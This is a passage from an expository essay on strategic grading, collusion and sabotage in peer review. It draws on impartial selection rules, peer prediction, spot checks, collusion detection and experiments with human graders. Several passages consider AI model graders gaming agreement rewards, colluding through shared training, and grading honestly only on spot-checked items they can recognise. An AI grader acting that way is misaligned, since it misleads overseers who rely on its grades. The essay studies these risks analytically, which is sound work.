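These quotas are rarely whole numbers. In an example with eight agents, four groups and five prizes, they are about 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Aziz and colleagues proved that no deterministic way of rounding such quotas can stay impartial and always award exactly *k* prizes, so their rule rounds by lottery and gives each group its quota on average. In simulations with 130 proposals and 30 grants, the rule chose about one fewer top proposal than a plain ranking by honest reviewers, and at worst two fewer, which is a small loss if the reviewers would otherwise cheat.

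The simulations imitate a pilot by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in which applicants each reviewed seven rival proposals. In *Impartial Peer Review*, Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues designed a rule for this setting that doesn't divide applicants into groups. It forms a pool from the top *k* proposals and any others whose applicants could have reached the top *k* by giving a zero to every proposal they reviewed. If each applicant writes *m* reviews, at most *m* applicants are in that position. Every proposal in the pool has the same chance of being selected, *k*/(*k* + *m*), so an applicant gains nothing by cheating into the top *k*.

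To keep this chance constant when the pool is small, the rule must sometimes fund nobody. This would matter little for a conference that accepts 413 papers and asks for ten reviews per person, because each paper in the pool has a 98% chance. With 30 grants and seven reviews per person, the chance is 81%, and the rule would award no grants up to 19% of the time. Kurokawa and colleagues suggest funding somewhat fewer proposals more often instead, while keeping each proposal's chance the same.

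### Paying graders for agreement

Under an impartial rule, C has no reason to lie about A, D and E, but also no reason to read their work, because a selfish grader does equally well whatever it reports. Even a small payment for honest work could change that, and Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection with peer prediction, which pays graders according to how their reports relate to other graders' reports when the true quality is unknown. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, see the lack of any incentive for careful reviewing as one of two major drawbacks of the current peer-review system.

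The NSF pilot used a cruder rule that gave a reviewer's own proposal a small bonus if the reviewer's rankings agreed with the consensus. Aziz and colleagues object that this rewards guessing what others think. The bonus also makes the rule partial again, since a review now affects the reviewer's own chances. The reward for reviewing has to be separate from the contest, such as money for people or training reward for a model.

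Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original form of peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose graders X and Y read the same work. The organiser uses X's report to forecast Y's, and pays X according to how well the forecast fits. If Y is honest, X does best by being honest too, because the true report produces the best forecast. But to make the forecast, the organiser needs to know in advance how quality varies and how accurate graders are.

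Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided this requirement in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Their rule rewards agreement on the same work and penalizes agreement across unrelated works. Suppose that grades are either "good" or "bad", that half of all works are good, and that a careful reader is right nine times out of ten. X and Y both grade work 1, only X grades work 2, and only Y grades work 3. Each earns a point if their grades for work 1 match, and loses a point if X's grade for work 2 matches Y's grade for work 3.

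If both graders read carefully, they agree on work 1 when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One's grade for work 2 matches the other's grade for work 3 half the time by chance, so the average payment is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If both give every work the top grade, both pairs of grades always match, and the payment is 1 − 1 = 0.

| What both graders do | Same work | Unrelated works | Average payment |
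| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Give everything the top grade | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each grade | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Call long works good and short ones bad | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

X can't gain by inflating grades alone, either. If X calls everything good while Y is honest, they agree half the time on work 1 and half the time across the other two works, so X again earns zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest grading is an equilibrium in their model and that no other equilibrium gives graders a higher reward.

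### Agreement on something cheaper than quality

The last row of the table shows a case where this result fails. Suppose half of the works are long and length has nothing to do with quality. Graders who grade only by length always agree on the same work, but their grades for unrelated works match only half the time. They earn 0.50, more than honest graders, without reading anything. A lone honest grader among them would earn zero on average.

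Dasgupta and Ghosh's model leaves out signals that graders can observe with little effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), showed that the problem is unavoidable for peer prediction whenever graders can coordinate on such a signal. Deducting the agreement between grades of different works removes the reward for giving every work the same grade, but not the reward for following a signal that varies from work to work, because quality also varies from work to work.

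People have to settle on a convention such as grading by length, but language models that learned from much of the same text may share one from the start. If two models both mistake confident prose for correctness, they make the same errors on the same work without intending to collude, and peer prediction rewards them for agreeing. Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.609 between the scores of two judges in their panel, and they warn that judges may agree because of shared preferences, training data or systematic errors.

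Training on such payments could make matters worse, because it would strengthen whatever best predicts the other grader's report. A feature of the text that is easy to detect may predict that report better than quality does. The problem is most extreme when the graders are copies of one model, since they can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose that trusted graders mark a random sample of the works. A grader who marked a work in the sample is paid for matching the trusted grade. Otherwise, the grader gets a flat payment that doesn't depend on what the other graders said.

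Suppose that reading a work takes effort equivalent to one point, that matching the trusted grade earns ten points, and that the trusted grade is always correct. A grader who reads carefully matches it 90% of the time, and one who judges by length matches it 50% of the time. If the organiser checks a fraction *q* of the works, reading raises the expected reward by 10 × 0.4 × *q* points, which makes up for the effort once *q* reaches 25%.

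Deterring a favour takes more checking. If a false grade is worth five points to the grader because an ally will return the favour, and it cuts the chance of a match from 90% to 10%, the organiser has to check 62.5% of the works. Raising the reward for a match from 10 points to 50 would reduce this to 12.5%.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for a large class of peer-prediction schemes, spot checks alone give stronger guarantees with fewer checks than spot checks combined with peer prediction. The length example shows why. A grader who starts to read carefully while the others go by length loses an average of half a point in agreement payments, and the spot checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading.

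For AI graders, spot checks are easy when a program can verify the answer, as with many coding and mathematics tasks. For research ideas or essays, they require the expert work that peer grading was supposed to save. The checked works also have to look like all the others, because a model that could recognise them would need to grade only those honestly.

### Looking for rings afterwards

If colluders gain more from a deal than they expect to lose through spot checks, the organiser has to look for traces in the scores. The test by Stelmakh and colleagues looks for individuals who rank strategically. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look for groups, using an idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions. Such an auction charges bidders for the effect of their presence on everyone else, which the auctioneer finds by working out the result with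 and without them. Rabinovitz and colleagues delete a suspected group's reviews, recompute the outcome, and calculate three scores:

- *Promotion* is the number of places that the group's own papers lose when its reviews disappear, as a percentage of all places.
- *Suppression* is the total rise in the mean scores of outsiders' papers.
- *Disagreement* is the average variance of the scores that the group's own papers received. It is high when allies praise a paper that honest reviewers dislike.

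In the six-agent example, deleting C's and D's grades returns both prizes to A and B, so promotion is 100%. A's mean rises from 6.33 back to 8, so suppression is 1.67. To check whether these scores are unusual, the method also computes them for 200 random groups of the same size. It flags the suspected group if fewer than about 1% of the random groups score as high.

No conference has published a list of its real colluders, so Rabinovitz and colleagues simulated them. They randomly assigned 10,022 reviews of 2,594 papers from ICLR 2021, a large machine-learning conference, to simulated reviewers and made some of those reviewers collude. Ring members were 2.5 times as likely as others to receive an ally's paper. With all three scores combined, the method detected most rings of about 20 members almost every time. The promotion score alone was that reliable only once rings had about 50 members.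 The disagreement score alone required at least 80 members, and it missed subtle tactics at every ring size.

In a smaller data set, with 136 reviewers, the combined method needed a ring of about 25 members to work, and the disagreement score never worked. Rings wrote so many of the reviews of their members' papers that few honest reviewers were left to disagree with them. The method also fails once a ring makes up half of the reviewers, because the ring then determines what looks normal. A panel of AI graders built mostly on one model could reach that point without any plan to collude.

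Each score raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of the tests on honest data. Flagging a group whenever any of the three scores is unusual could triple that rate. More seriously, the honest groups in these tests were random and shared no tastes. Real researchers in one field, or models from one family, may honestly prefer each other's work, so their scores could look like a ring's. The reported rate doesn't cover this case.

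Comparing a colluding pair with random pairs also works poorly in small panels. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, so the colluding pair itself makes up about 1.5% of the random draws. Even if its score is the most extreme, the pair will usually not fall below the 1% threshold.

The organiser also has to know whom to suspect. To search for unknown rings, Rabinovitz and colleagues clustered 6,385 reviewers by research topic and institution, then added and removed members one at a time to make each cluster look as suspicious as possible. They measured suspicion with three scores, each of which produced its own list of suspects. The combined list included about 80% of the ring's actual members, but only about 55% of the people on it were guilty. For large rings, over 90% of the names on at least two lists were correct, but these names covered only about a fifth of the members. In a run without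 collusion, the search found no significant group.

The figure of 55% makes the combined list look more accurate than it is for small rings. The list had about 150 names even when the ring was small, so with a ring of 30, at least 120 of the people on it were innocent. Being on the list is therefore not sufficient grounds for punishment. Rabinovitz and colleagues propose milder uses, such as preventing people on the list from reviewing each other. A partition rule can do this by putting suspects in the same group. They can still compete for prizes, and a false alarm does little harm to an innocent grader.

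## Laboratory experiments with people who grade each other

Laboratory experiments can supply some of the inputs these models lack. In several, researchers paid people to grade each other and changed one feature of the arrangement at a time.

### Grading a die

In *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments*, Li and colleagues tested their model of kind and spiteful graders in a 2023 online experiment with participants from Britain and the United States. Each grader rolled a die in private, and the number they reported set another participant's pay. A 1 paid £1, a 2 paid £2 and so on up to £5, but a 6 paid nothing, so honest reports would pay £2.50 on average.

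Replacing work with a die roll lets experimenters separate how people report from how well they perform. With real work, two colleagues who give each other high marks may both have done well, and people may work harder or less hard depending on who will judge them. The odds of a die roll are the same in every condition, and one person's roll doesn't affect their partner's. If average reports differ between conditions, or if partners' reports rise and fall together, the cause must be the reporting or chance. But the experimenters never see the rolls either, so they can detect lies only in averages.

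The experiment had four conditions. In the one-way condition, graders knew that the person they reported for would not report for them. In simultaneous pairs, two people reported for each other without seeing the other's report. In sequential pairs, the second mover saw the first mover's report before making their own. In the chain, A reported for B, who saw the report and then reported for C. C reported for nobody, and A's pay was a random amount.

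| Condition | Reports | Average | Share reporting £5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reporting | – | £2.50 | 16.7% |
| One-way | 165 | £2.66 | 21.8% |
| Simultaneous pairs | 163 | £2.88 | 24.5% |
| Sequential pairs, first mover | 151 | £3.05 | 30.5% |
| Sequential pairs, second mover | 151 | £2.79 | 19.2% |
| Chain, A | 155 | £3.05 | 28.4% |
| Chain, B | 155 | £2.83 | 17.4% |

The £3.05 that first movers gave is only weak evidence of the padding that the model predicts. A gap as large as the £0.17 between them and simultaneous graders would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33). More importantly, A gave the same £3.05 in the chain, where B couldn't repay it. First movers in both conditions gave about £0.39 more than one-way graders (p between 0.05 and 0.06), but Li and colleagues had not planned this comparison. People may be generous when they move first in a small group,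 whether or not they can get anything back.

For each extra pound they received from the first mover, second movers raised their own report by about 13 pence. In the chain, each extra pound that B received lowered B's report for C by about 3 pence, which is effectively no response. The £0.16 difference between these slopes is the main evidence for reciprocity in the experiment. The regression gives it a p-value below 0.01, but the margin of error is based on only seven experimental sessions, and margins based on so few tend to be too narrow. The plain correlation between partners' reports was 0.14, with a p-value just under 0.1. The data did not support either of Li and colleagues' two additional preregistered hypotheses, that simultaneous pairs would give more than one-way graders and that generosity would pass along the chain.

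A first mover who cared only about money should have reported a 5 every time, because the report cost nothing and each extra pound brought back 13 pence on average. Fewer than a third of first movers did, and more than half of those would have rolled a 5 anyway.

### Colleagues who grade each other repeatedly

*Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* (Leek, Taub and Pineda, 2011) studied people who knew each other, unlike the dice players, who were strangers and met once. The participants were 50 members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University, and each laboratory played a 40-minute game. At any moment, players could answer a multiple-choice question or review a colleague's answer and accept or reject it. The two players with the most accepted answers could each win $5. In three laboratories, players saw who had accepted or rejected their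 answers, and a public screen showed how many answers each person had accepted. In the other three, reviewers were anonymous.

When reviewers were named, each acceptance a player gave raised the chance that a colleague would accept the player's next answer by 2% (p = 0.047). Players completed about 13 reviews each, so the advantage could add up. The effect was not significant when reviewers were anonymous. However, the named version changed two things at once, so players may have repaid colleagues who had accepted their answers, or they may have rewarded whoever looked generous on the public screen.

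When reviewers were named, both people in 22% of pairs accepted each other's answers more often than average, compared with 9% when reviewers were anonymous. These people's reviews were 11% more accurate than other people's, although one would expect such pairs to accept wrong answers. I suspect ability explains some of this. Two people who are good at the questions will accept each other's correct answers and so count as a cooperative pair. Leek and colleagues adjusted for how often the solvers were right, but people who solve the questions well are probably better reviewers too. The questions also had definite answers, so a reviewer who wanted to do a favour often didn't need to lie.

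### Marking down rivals

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, built a small imitation of scientific publishing. Their 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and entered them in one of several exhibitions. Each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without either side knowing the other's name. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the people who drew them.

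In one condition, the experimenters paid a fixed amount for every displayed picture, so keeping someone else's picture out raised nobody's pay. In the competitive condition, the successful authors divided the reward, so keeping out one of five, for example, would raise the others' shares from a fifth to a quarter.

In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti reports that a consistent number of reviewers in the competitive condition deliberately marked down pictures entered for the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed with each other less and rejected more pictures. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, so some of the disagreement could have come from reviewers judging unfamiliar work. To address this, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders, which showed that reviewers under competition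 rejected more high-quality pictures.

An experiment with envelopes measures the size of sabotage better, because an outsider counted the work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students prepared letters for the post in groups of eight. After half an hour, the students counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier later counted and rated all the envelopes. Students earned $1 per unit of adjusted output, which is the count multiplied by the quality.

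In the tournaments, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25, about twice what most students earned from the envelopes. In one version, only the experimenter's marks affected pay. In the other, pay depended on the average of the marks from the experimenter and the seven rivals.

| | Letter carrier's figure | Peers' figure | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prize | 11.12 | 11.74 | +0.61 |
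| $25 prize, peers' marks don't count | 12.29 | 11.34 | −0.95 |
| $25 prize, peers' marks count | 9.63 | 7.60 | −2.03 |

The slightly generous marks without a prize could be due to chance (p = 0.30), and the markdown when peers' marks didn't count is borderline significant (p = 0.09). The markdown of 2.03 is highly significant.

Students marked rivals down by 0.95 even when it couldn't help them, so Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the sabotage to an emotional response to competition and the other 53% to strategy. This split assumes that students would otherwise have given exactly honest marks. Measured instead from the generous marks they gave without a prize, the total shift is 2.64, and 59% of it appears even when the marks have no consequences. On either calculation, roughly half of what looks like strategic grading isn't strategic. An experiment with only the conditions in the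 first and last rows could not have shown this.

Students were more selective about whom they sabotaged when sabotage required a plain lie. They systematically undercounted a rival's envelopes only if their marks counted and the rival had produced more than they had. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that students would have reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as three. Sabotage was more widespread in marks for quality, which is easier to argue about. Among students with equal output, the estimated quality marks were 0.10 below the letter carrier's when marks didn't count, and 0.19 below when they did.

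Most students stopped far short of the most profitable lie, which was to give every rival a zero. Even when the counts affected the prize, just under half were exactly right. In about 280 counts, students reported a rival's output as below five envelopes 22 times and as zero nine times.

The possibility of sabotage also discouraged work. Students produced an average of 14.8 envelopes in the tournament without sabotage and 12.3 in the one that allowed it. Only 60% of students in the tournament that allowed sabotage expected their rivals to count correctly, and these expectations statistically accounted for the fall in adjusted output. Students who expected honest counts also undercounted each rival by about 0.9 envelopes less than the other students did. They may have been reciprocating the behaviour they expected, but students reported their expectations after marking their rivals, and those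 who had just cheated may have found it comforting to assume that others cheated too.

### Students told to cheat

The envelope experiment measured how much people would manipulate their grading without being told to. Stelmakh and colleagues instead instructed 55 students on a graduate AI course to manipulate their rankings, to see which strategies people would find if they had no scruples.

Each student played one of 20 contestants with values from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others and ranked those four. An honest ranking put the highest value first. The final order depended on the sum of the positions each contestant received. In the first four rounds, the opponents were programs that ranked honestly, and students learned after each round whether their ranking had helped them. In the fifth round, the students played against each other.

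Half of the students whose strategy was clear began by reversing the honest ranking. This helps strong contestants and hurts weak ones, so it gains nothing on average. Nearly all of them then moved to what Stelmakh and colleagues call the Distance strategy, which ranks the other contestants from the furthest to the nearest. A student with a value of 10 who sees 16, 12, 7 and 2 would submit the order 2, 16, 7, 12. This puts the two close rivals at the bottom and gives the top places to contestants too far away to matter. If everyone else is honest, the Distance strategy helps contestants at every position.

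The table shows each strategy's share of the answers that Stelmakh and colleagues could classify, followed by the detection rates of their statistical test.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Distance | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Other strategies | 13% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 16% |
| Detected, with honest reference rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
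| Detected, without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The 16% in the last round predicted that everyone else would use Distance, and worked out who their close rivals would be in that case.

The test, which checks whether graders' rankings depend on their own work, has three steps:

1. For each grader, take the final place of the grader's own work and subtract the average place it would have reached if the grader had ranked the same works at random. Add up these differences for all graders.
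2. Keep every ranking as it is, but shuffle the authorship, so that each grader counts as the author of some work that they didn't grade. Compute the sum again, and repeat this about 100 times.
3. If the real authorship gives a more favourable sum than about 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that some graders were strategic.

The real authorship is easier to see when graders cheat, because a grader with a value of 10 who used Distance helped the contestant with a value of 10 far more than they helped a contestant picked at random.

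The figures in the last row are low because the test detects only manipulation that works. The students had adapted to honest opponents, but the experimenters applied the test to groups of 20 students who were all cheating, where a strategy that works against honest opponents may fail. Honest reference rankings, for example from an instructor, solve this problem by letting the test evaluate each grader as if everyone else had been honest. Without reference rankings, the detection rate in rounds 2 and 4 was below 5%, the false alarm rate the test allows on honest data. An organiser without such rankings would need to pool results from many classes.

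Stelmakh and colleagues blame the 9% in the last round on an unlucky choice of who graded whom, because the test did better in simulations that redrew the assignments. But the 100% in round 4 also comes from a single assignment, so neither figure is very reliable. The reference rankings don't have to be perfect, since the test still worked in simulations where they put contestants three points apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. But the test can't identify individual cheats.

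The experiment measures how well people can cheat, not how inclined they are to do it. With feedback, students needed about three rounds to find a good way to cheat. The envelope students had an easier problem and real money at stake, but most of them still held back.

### How large are favours and sabotage?

The dice and envelope experiments used different scales, but their distortions can be compared as percentages of the largest possible distortion. First movers in the dice experiment inflated by an average of £0.55 out of a possible £2.50, or 22%. In the envelope experiment, students whose marks counted took off 2.03 units out of a possible 9.63, or 21%.

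These totals are similar, but only the markdown changed with the consequences of grading. Among the envelope students, it rose from 8% to 21% when marks affected the prize. Among first movers with dice, inflation was 22% whether or not the recipient could repay it. So the experiments give better support for strategic sabotage than for favours done in the hope of a return.

The experiments give some support for the idea that people return favours. Second movers gave 13 pence more for each pound they received, so one who received £5 would give about £0.65 more than one who received nothing, or 13% of the scale. Second movers had nothing left to gain, so their response looks more like gratitude than the strategic reciprocity Li and colleagues see in it. A calculating first mover could still exploit that gratitude.

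### Who could retaliate?

Graders can retaliate against a bad score only if they see it before they grade and have a way to punish whoever gave it. In the envelope experiment, students marked each other without first seeing their own marks. Stelmakh and colleagues' students also ranked without knowing how others had ranked them in that round. Reviewers in the art exhibition game were anonymous, so authors couldn't target whoever had scored them badly. These three experiments therefore measure rivalry rather than retaliation, while the one-way and simultaneous dice conditions measure only inflation.

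Players in the named version of Leek and colleagues' game could retaliate, but the published result is about whether players returned acceptances, not rejections. Among the experiments discussed here, only the sequential pairs in the dice experiment could still provide evidence about retaliation.

In Li and colleagues' frequency table, the 33 second movers who had received £0 or £1 gave back £2.48 on average, almost exactly the honest figure. In the chain, the 34 people who had received equally little passed on an average of £2.88 to someone else. If the difference is real, people responded to a low score by withholding generosity from whoever gave it, which is milder than marking that person down. But with so few people, a gap of £0.40 could easily be due to chance.

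A low die report is also a weak provocation. A report of zero may be an honest report of a 6, and most zeros probably were honest, because first movers reported zero less often than fair dice would produce it. A low roll also doesn't insult the recipient's work. The weak response to low reports is therefore little evidence of how an author would react to a harsh review.

### Small stakes and strangers

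The most anyone could win from a single score or prize was £5 in the dice experiment, $5 in the laboratory game and $25 in the envelope experiment. Larger differences in pay appear to increase sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, found more sabotage when the gap between prizes was wider, and less when the instructions called it "sabotage". Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, ran tournaments among Indian vegetable packers that paid out the same total but varied how equally it was divided. When the packers evaluated each other, sabotage rose sharply with inequality. The envelope experiment may therefore understate what people would do to win a promotion. None of these experiments varied the stakes for favours, so they don't show whether a larger reward would make people more willing to trade them or more afraid of getting caught.

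The dice experiment also leaves out the main reason for self-interested graders to cooperate, which is the threat of losing years of generous scores. Its players met only once, so *d*, the weight of future rounds in the repeated-grading inequality, is zero. They could still grade generously out of gratitude. Leek and colleagues' players did have a future together, but little reason to let a $5 game affect it. Online marketplaces where buyers and sellers rate each other by name come closer to testing the threat, because a bad rating can reduce a seller's sales.

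## Records from online courses, marketplaces and judging panels

People also grade each other, sometimes for years, when course certificates, sales or medals depend on the scores. The records contain far more scores than any laboratory experiment, and the stakes are often larger. But no experimenter held the work fixed, so researchers need another way to tell strategic scores from honest ones.

### Online courses

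Massive open online courses (MOOCs) use peer grading because staff cannot mark thousands of designs or essays. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh et al., 2013) describes the first large online course to use peer grading, a class on interface design taught from Stanford. Students practised on work that staff had already graded, and then each graded five random submissions. Staff had also graded one of the five, but the students did not know this. Graders and the students they graded did not see each other's names, and each submission received the median of its peer grades.

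| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer median within 5% of the staff grade | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Peer median within 10% of the staff grade | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Peer median below the staff grade | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Peer median above the staff grade | 40.2% | 46.4% |

Peers were more often too strict in the first run and more often too generous in the second, so neither sabotage nor inflation dominated. Going from five graders to 101 raised the share of grades within 10% of the staff grade by only about eight percentage points. Individual errors mostly cancel out among 101 people, so the remaining disagreement was largely a difference of opinion between the students as a group and the one staff member who graded the work.

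In *Peer Grading in a MOOC*, Luo, Robinson and Park studied 1,825 maps from a geography course, each graded by five students. Only about a quarter of the variation in individual grades came from differences between the maps. The average of five grades was much more reliable (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it correlated at 0.66 with the instructor's grades on a sample of 93 maps.

On that sample, students gave 9.10 points out of 12 on average and the instructor gave 8.68. The students may have been slightly lenient, but two of the maps had gone offline by the time the instructor graded them, and the instructor gave both a zero. If the students had given those maps 10 points each, the two zeros would explain about half of the difference between the averages.

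### Why these courses leave little room for strategy

Most of the conditions for strategic grading were missing from the Stanford course. Students needed an average of 80% for a certificate, which carried no university credit, and a classmate's low grade didn't help them get it. They also had almost no chance to trade favours. The first assignment had 2,732 submissions, and each student graded four classmates besides the submission that staff had graded. The chance that one of those four was also grading the student was about 16 in 2,731, or 0.6%. On the last assignment, with 698 submissions, it was 2.3%. Neither student would have known they were grading each other.

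Of the scores students gave, only their self-assessments could raise their own grades. If a student's self-assessment was less than 5% away from the peer median, the student received the higher of the two. A student trying to exploit this rule would therefore aim slightly above the expected peer grade, since overshooting by more than 5% gained nothing. The median self-assessment was 6% above the peer grade in the first run and 7.5% in the second. This looks more like students overrating their work than gaming the rule, although they couldn't know the peer grade in advance.

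Kulkarni and colleagues also ran an experiment with 756 students. One group saw a note above the grading form showing whether they had graded too high, too low or about right on the previous assignment, and the other group saw nothing. The typical error was 6.77% with the note and 7.74% without it. Students who give false grades on purpose already know the grades are false, so the improvement suggests that at least some of the error was unintentional. The note may also have reminded students that staff were checking.

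Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, tried to correct the errors afterwards, using 63,199 grades from the same course. In their simplest model, a grade is the sum of the work's true score, random noise and the grader's bias, which is a fixed number of points that the grader adds to or takes off everyone's work. The full model reduced the typical error from 7.95 to 5.30 percentage points in the first run and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. Subtracting each grader's estimated bias accounted for 95% of the improvement in the first run.

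This kind of correction also removes the crudest forms of strategic grading, in which a grader marks everyone down or gives everyone top marks. It does much less against a grader who picks targets. Suppose a grader scores four works honestly and takes 20 points off a fifth. The grader's average bias is −4, so a simple correction adds four points to all five works. The fifth work is still 16 points too low, and each of the other four is now four points too high.

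The errors show little sign of such targeting. Piech and colleagues found that students were least biased when they graded classmates with grades similar to their own. The best students marked down the worst work, and the weakest students marked up the best work. Students who cheat with the Distance strategy are instead most biased against classmates close to their own level, because their closest rivals are their main targets. Nobody in this course had rivals, so the result is weak evidence of how the same students would grade in a contest.

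This method can't detect shared inflation, because Piech and colleagues treated the average opinion of a large group of students as the true score. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, report classes where students gave every submission the maximum grade. Those grades would show no error when measured against the students' consensus. The students may have agreed to help each other, or each may have wanted to finish quickly.

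### Laziness looks like generosity

Lazy grading was easier to detect in a course on programming games in Python, because its staff could test much of the students' work automatically. In *Grading the Graders*, Lu, Warren and colleagues compared the peer grades on two assignments with the test results. When the tests found a fault that called for a deduction of at least one point, graders still gave full marks 53% of the time. They took off more than one point only 2% of the time when the tests found no fault.

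Lu and colleagues attribute these lopsided errors to a lack of effort rather than malice or inability. The platform took 20% off the grade of anyone who didn't grade their peers, and the quickest way to avoid the penalty was to give everyone a perfect score. The resulting scores look like inflation and could be mistaken for an exchange of favours.

In an experiment published in 2015, researchers tested whether students would grade better if other students rated their grading. 3,015 volunteers were randomly divided into three groups. The largest group rated other people's grading as good, neutral or bad, and saw how others had rated their own. The second group only had their own grading rated. The third was a control group. The ratings didn't affect anyone's grade, and they came from people rating random submissions, so students couldn't use them to retaliate against whoever had given them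 a bad grade.

Lu and colleagues counted a grading job as bad if the grader gave a faulty program full marks, took points off a program without detectable faults, or wrote no comments. On the second assignment, the share of bad jobs was 34.8% among students who rated others' grading, 40.2% among students who only had their own grading rated, and 41.6% in the control group. The first group did significantly better than the other two, whose difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing how others graded therefore changed how students graded, but knowing that someone would look at their grading had no noticeable effect.

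The improvement may have been mostly in the comments. On faulty programs, students who had rated others gave an average of 10.29 points and the control group gave 10.39, which is not quite a significant difference (p = 0.08).

Statistical correction has also worked less well outside MOOCs. In *Dynamics of Peer Grading* (2023, first released in 2016), de Alfaro and Shavlovsky analysed 113,169 reviews from CrowdGrader, a peer-grading website used mainly by universities and high schools. Piech and colleagues' method did no better than the "Olympic average", which discards the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) likewise found that statistical correction did not improve on simple baselines, because inconsistent grading caused more of the error than bias did.

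Large grading errors on CrowdGrader, measured against instructors' grades, were about five times as strongly associated with particular submissions as with the particular students grading them. This is weak evidence against habitual cheating, since a few students who cheated in every review would produce large errors that cluster around those students. This comparison wouldn't reveal students who each cheated once.

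### Students who answer back

Unlike the MOOCs, CrowdGrader let students rate each review they had received once grading was over, from one star ("factually wrong; bogus") to five ("very helpful"). By default, these ratings counted for 10% of the reviewer's own grade. They were meant to reward helpful reviews, but they also let students punish a reviewer for a low grade.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky looked at grades that differed from the Olympic average by more than 20%. Students gave the review one or two stars 6% of the time when their grade was that far above the average, and 44% of the time when it was that far below. The researchers attribute the difference of 38 percentage points to tit-for-tat, arguing that there is no reason for overly harsh reviews to be worse than overly generous ones.

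That assumption is doubtful. An earlier paper, *CrowdGrader* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2013), reported that some students couldn't open or run the programs they had to review. Their very low grades were the largest source of disagreement about the same submission. A student whose working program received such a grade could honestly call the review "factually wrong". The website soon let reviewers decline these tasks, but a reviewer could still give a harsh grade after missing something, and the student who submitted the work is the person most likely to notice.

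Gratitude for generous grades may also explain part of the 38 points. If reviews with ordinary grades drew low ratings 20% of the time, for example, harsh grades would add 24 points and generous ones would remove 14. The published comparison leaves out reviews with ordinary grades, so it can't separate punishing a low grade from letting a careless but generous review pass. Someone who read the reviews without seeing the grades could determine how many of the low ratings were deserved.

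Even with these doubts, the gap is far larger than any in the dice experiment, where a low report was a much weaker provocation. Students who gave a one-star rating had nothing to gain by it, because they already had their grade and didn't know who the reviewer was.

Anonymity didn't prevent the retaliation because the website put a rating button on each review, which let the student punish the reviewer without knowing their name. Retaliation depends on whether the injured party can penalize the grader, and a system can allow that while keeping every name secret.

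In the 2013 version, reviewers received ratings from −2 to +2. Negative ratings counted double, and the average determined up to 12.5% of the reviewer's grade. The website ignored one of each reviewer's lowest ratings to stop tit-for-tat. For a reviewer with five ratings, one −2 and four +2s left the grade unchanged, while two −2s and three +2s reduced the helpfulness score from 100% to 84% and the overall grade by two points out of 100. Without the safeguard, a single −2 would have lowered the overall grade by less than one point. These losses seem too small to frighten many students into inflating grades, especially as another 12.5% of the grade rewarded them for agreeing with the consensus.

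The designers nevertheless kept changing the system. In October 2014, CrowdGrader's *Students can now see what contributes to their grade* (2014) showed an example of a −2 rating that the website had classified as possible tit-for-tat and discarded. Discarding such ratings protects honest critics, but it also protects reviewers who are harsh and wrong, because an author's justified complaint looks the same as revenge. In November 2016, the website stopped showing students the individual grades they had received and removed the ratings. According to CrowdGrader's *NEW FOR NOVEMBER 2016* (2016), the designers considered bringing back a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the written comments. Students who see only the consensus grade can't tell from it which reviewer graded them harshly, although a hostile comment may suggest who did.

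Group projects are a harder case, since students who rate their teammates know each other and may have to work together again. The Center for Engaged Learning, citing a 2019 study by Sridharan, Tai and Boud, says students are less willing to criticise each other honestly when the feedback affects the other person's grade. This fits the definition of strategic grading because the students are responding to the stake, but their motive isn't necessarily selfish. They may fear a bad rating in return, or they may not want to hurt a classmate. Ratings of teammates also contain errors that look honest but favour the rater. *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers* (Ma, Riener and Xu, 2024) found a significant self-serving bias when economics students assessed their own and their teammates' contributions to group projects.

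A competitive mood can also make students grade more strictly. *Score-Group Framing Negatively Impacts Peer Evaluations* (Durkin, Rossano and Klemmer, 2018) reports two studies in which students grouped by score graded their peers more strictly than students grouped by location. Like the envelope students, who marked rivals down even when the marks didn't count, people who see each other as competitors may grade more strictly without planning to win.

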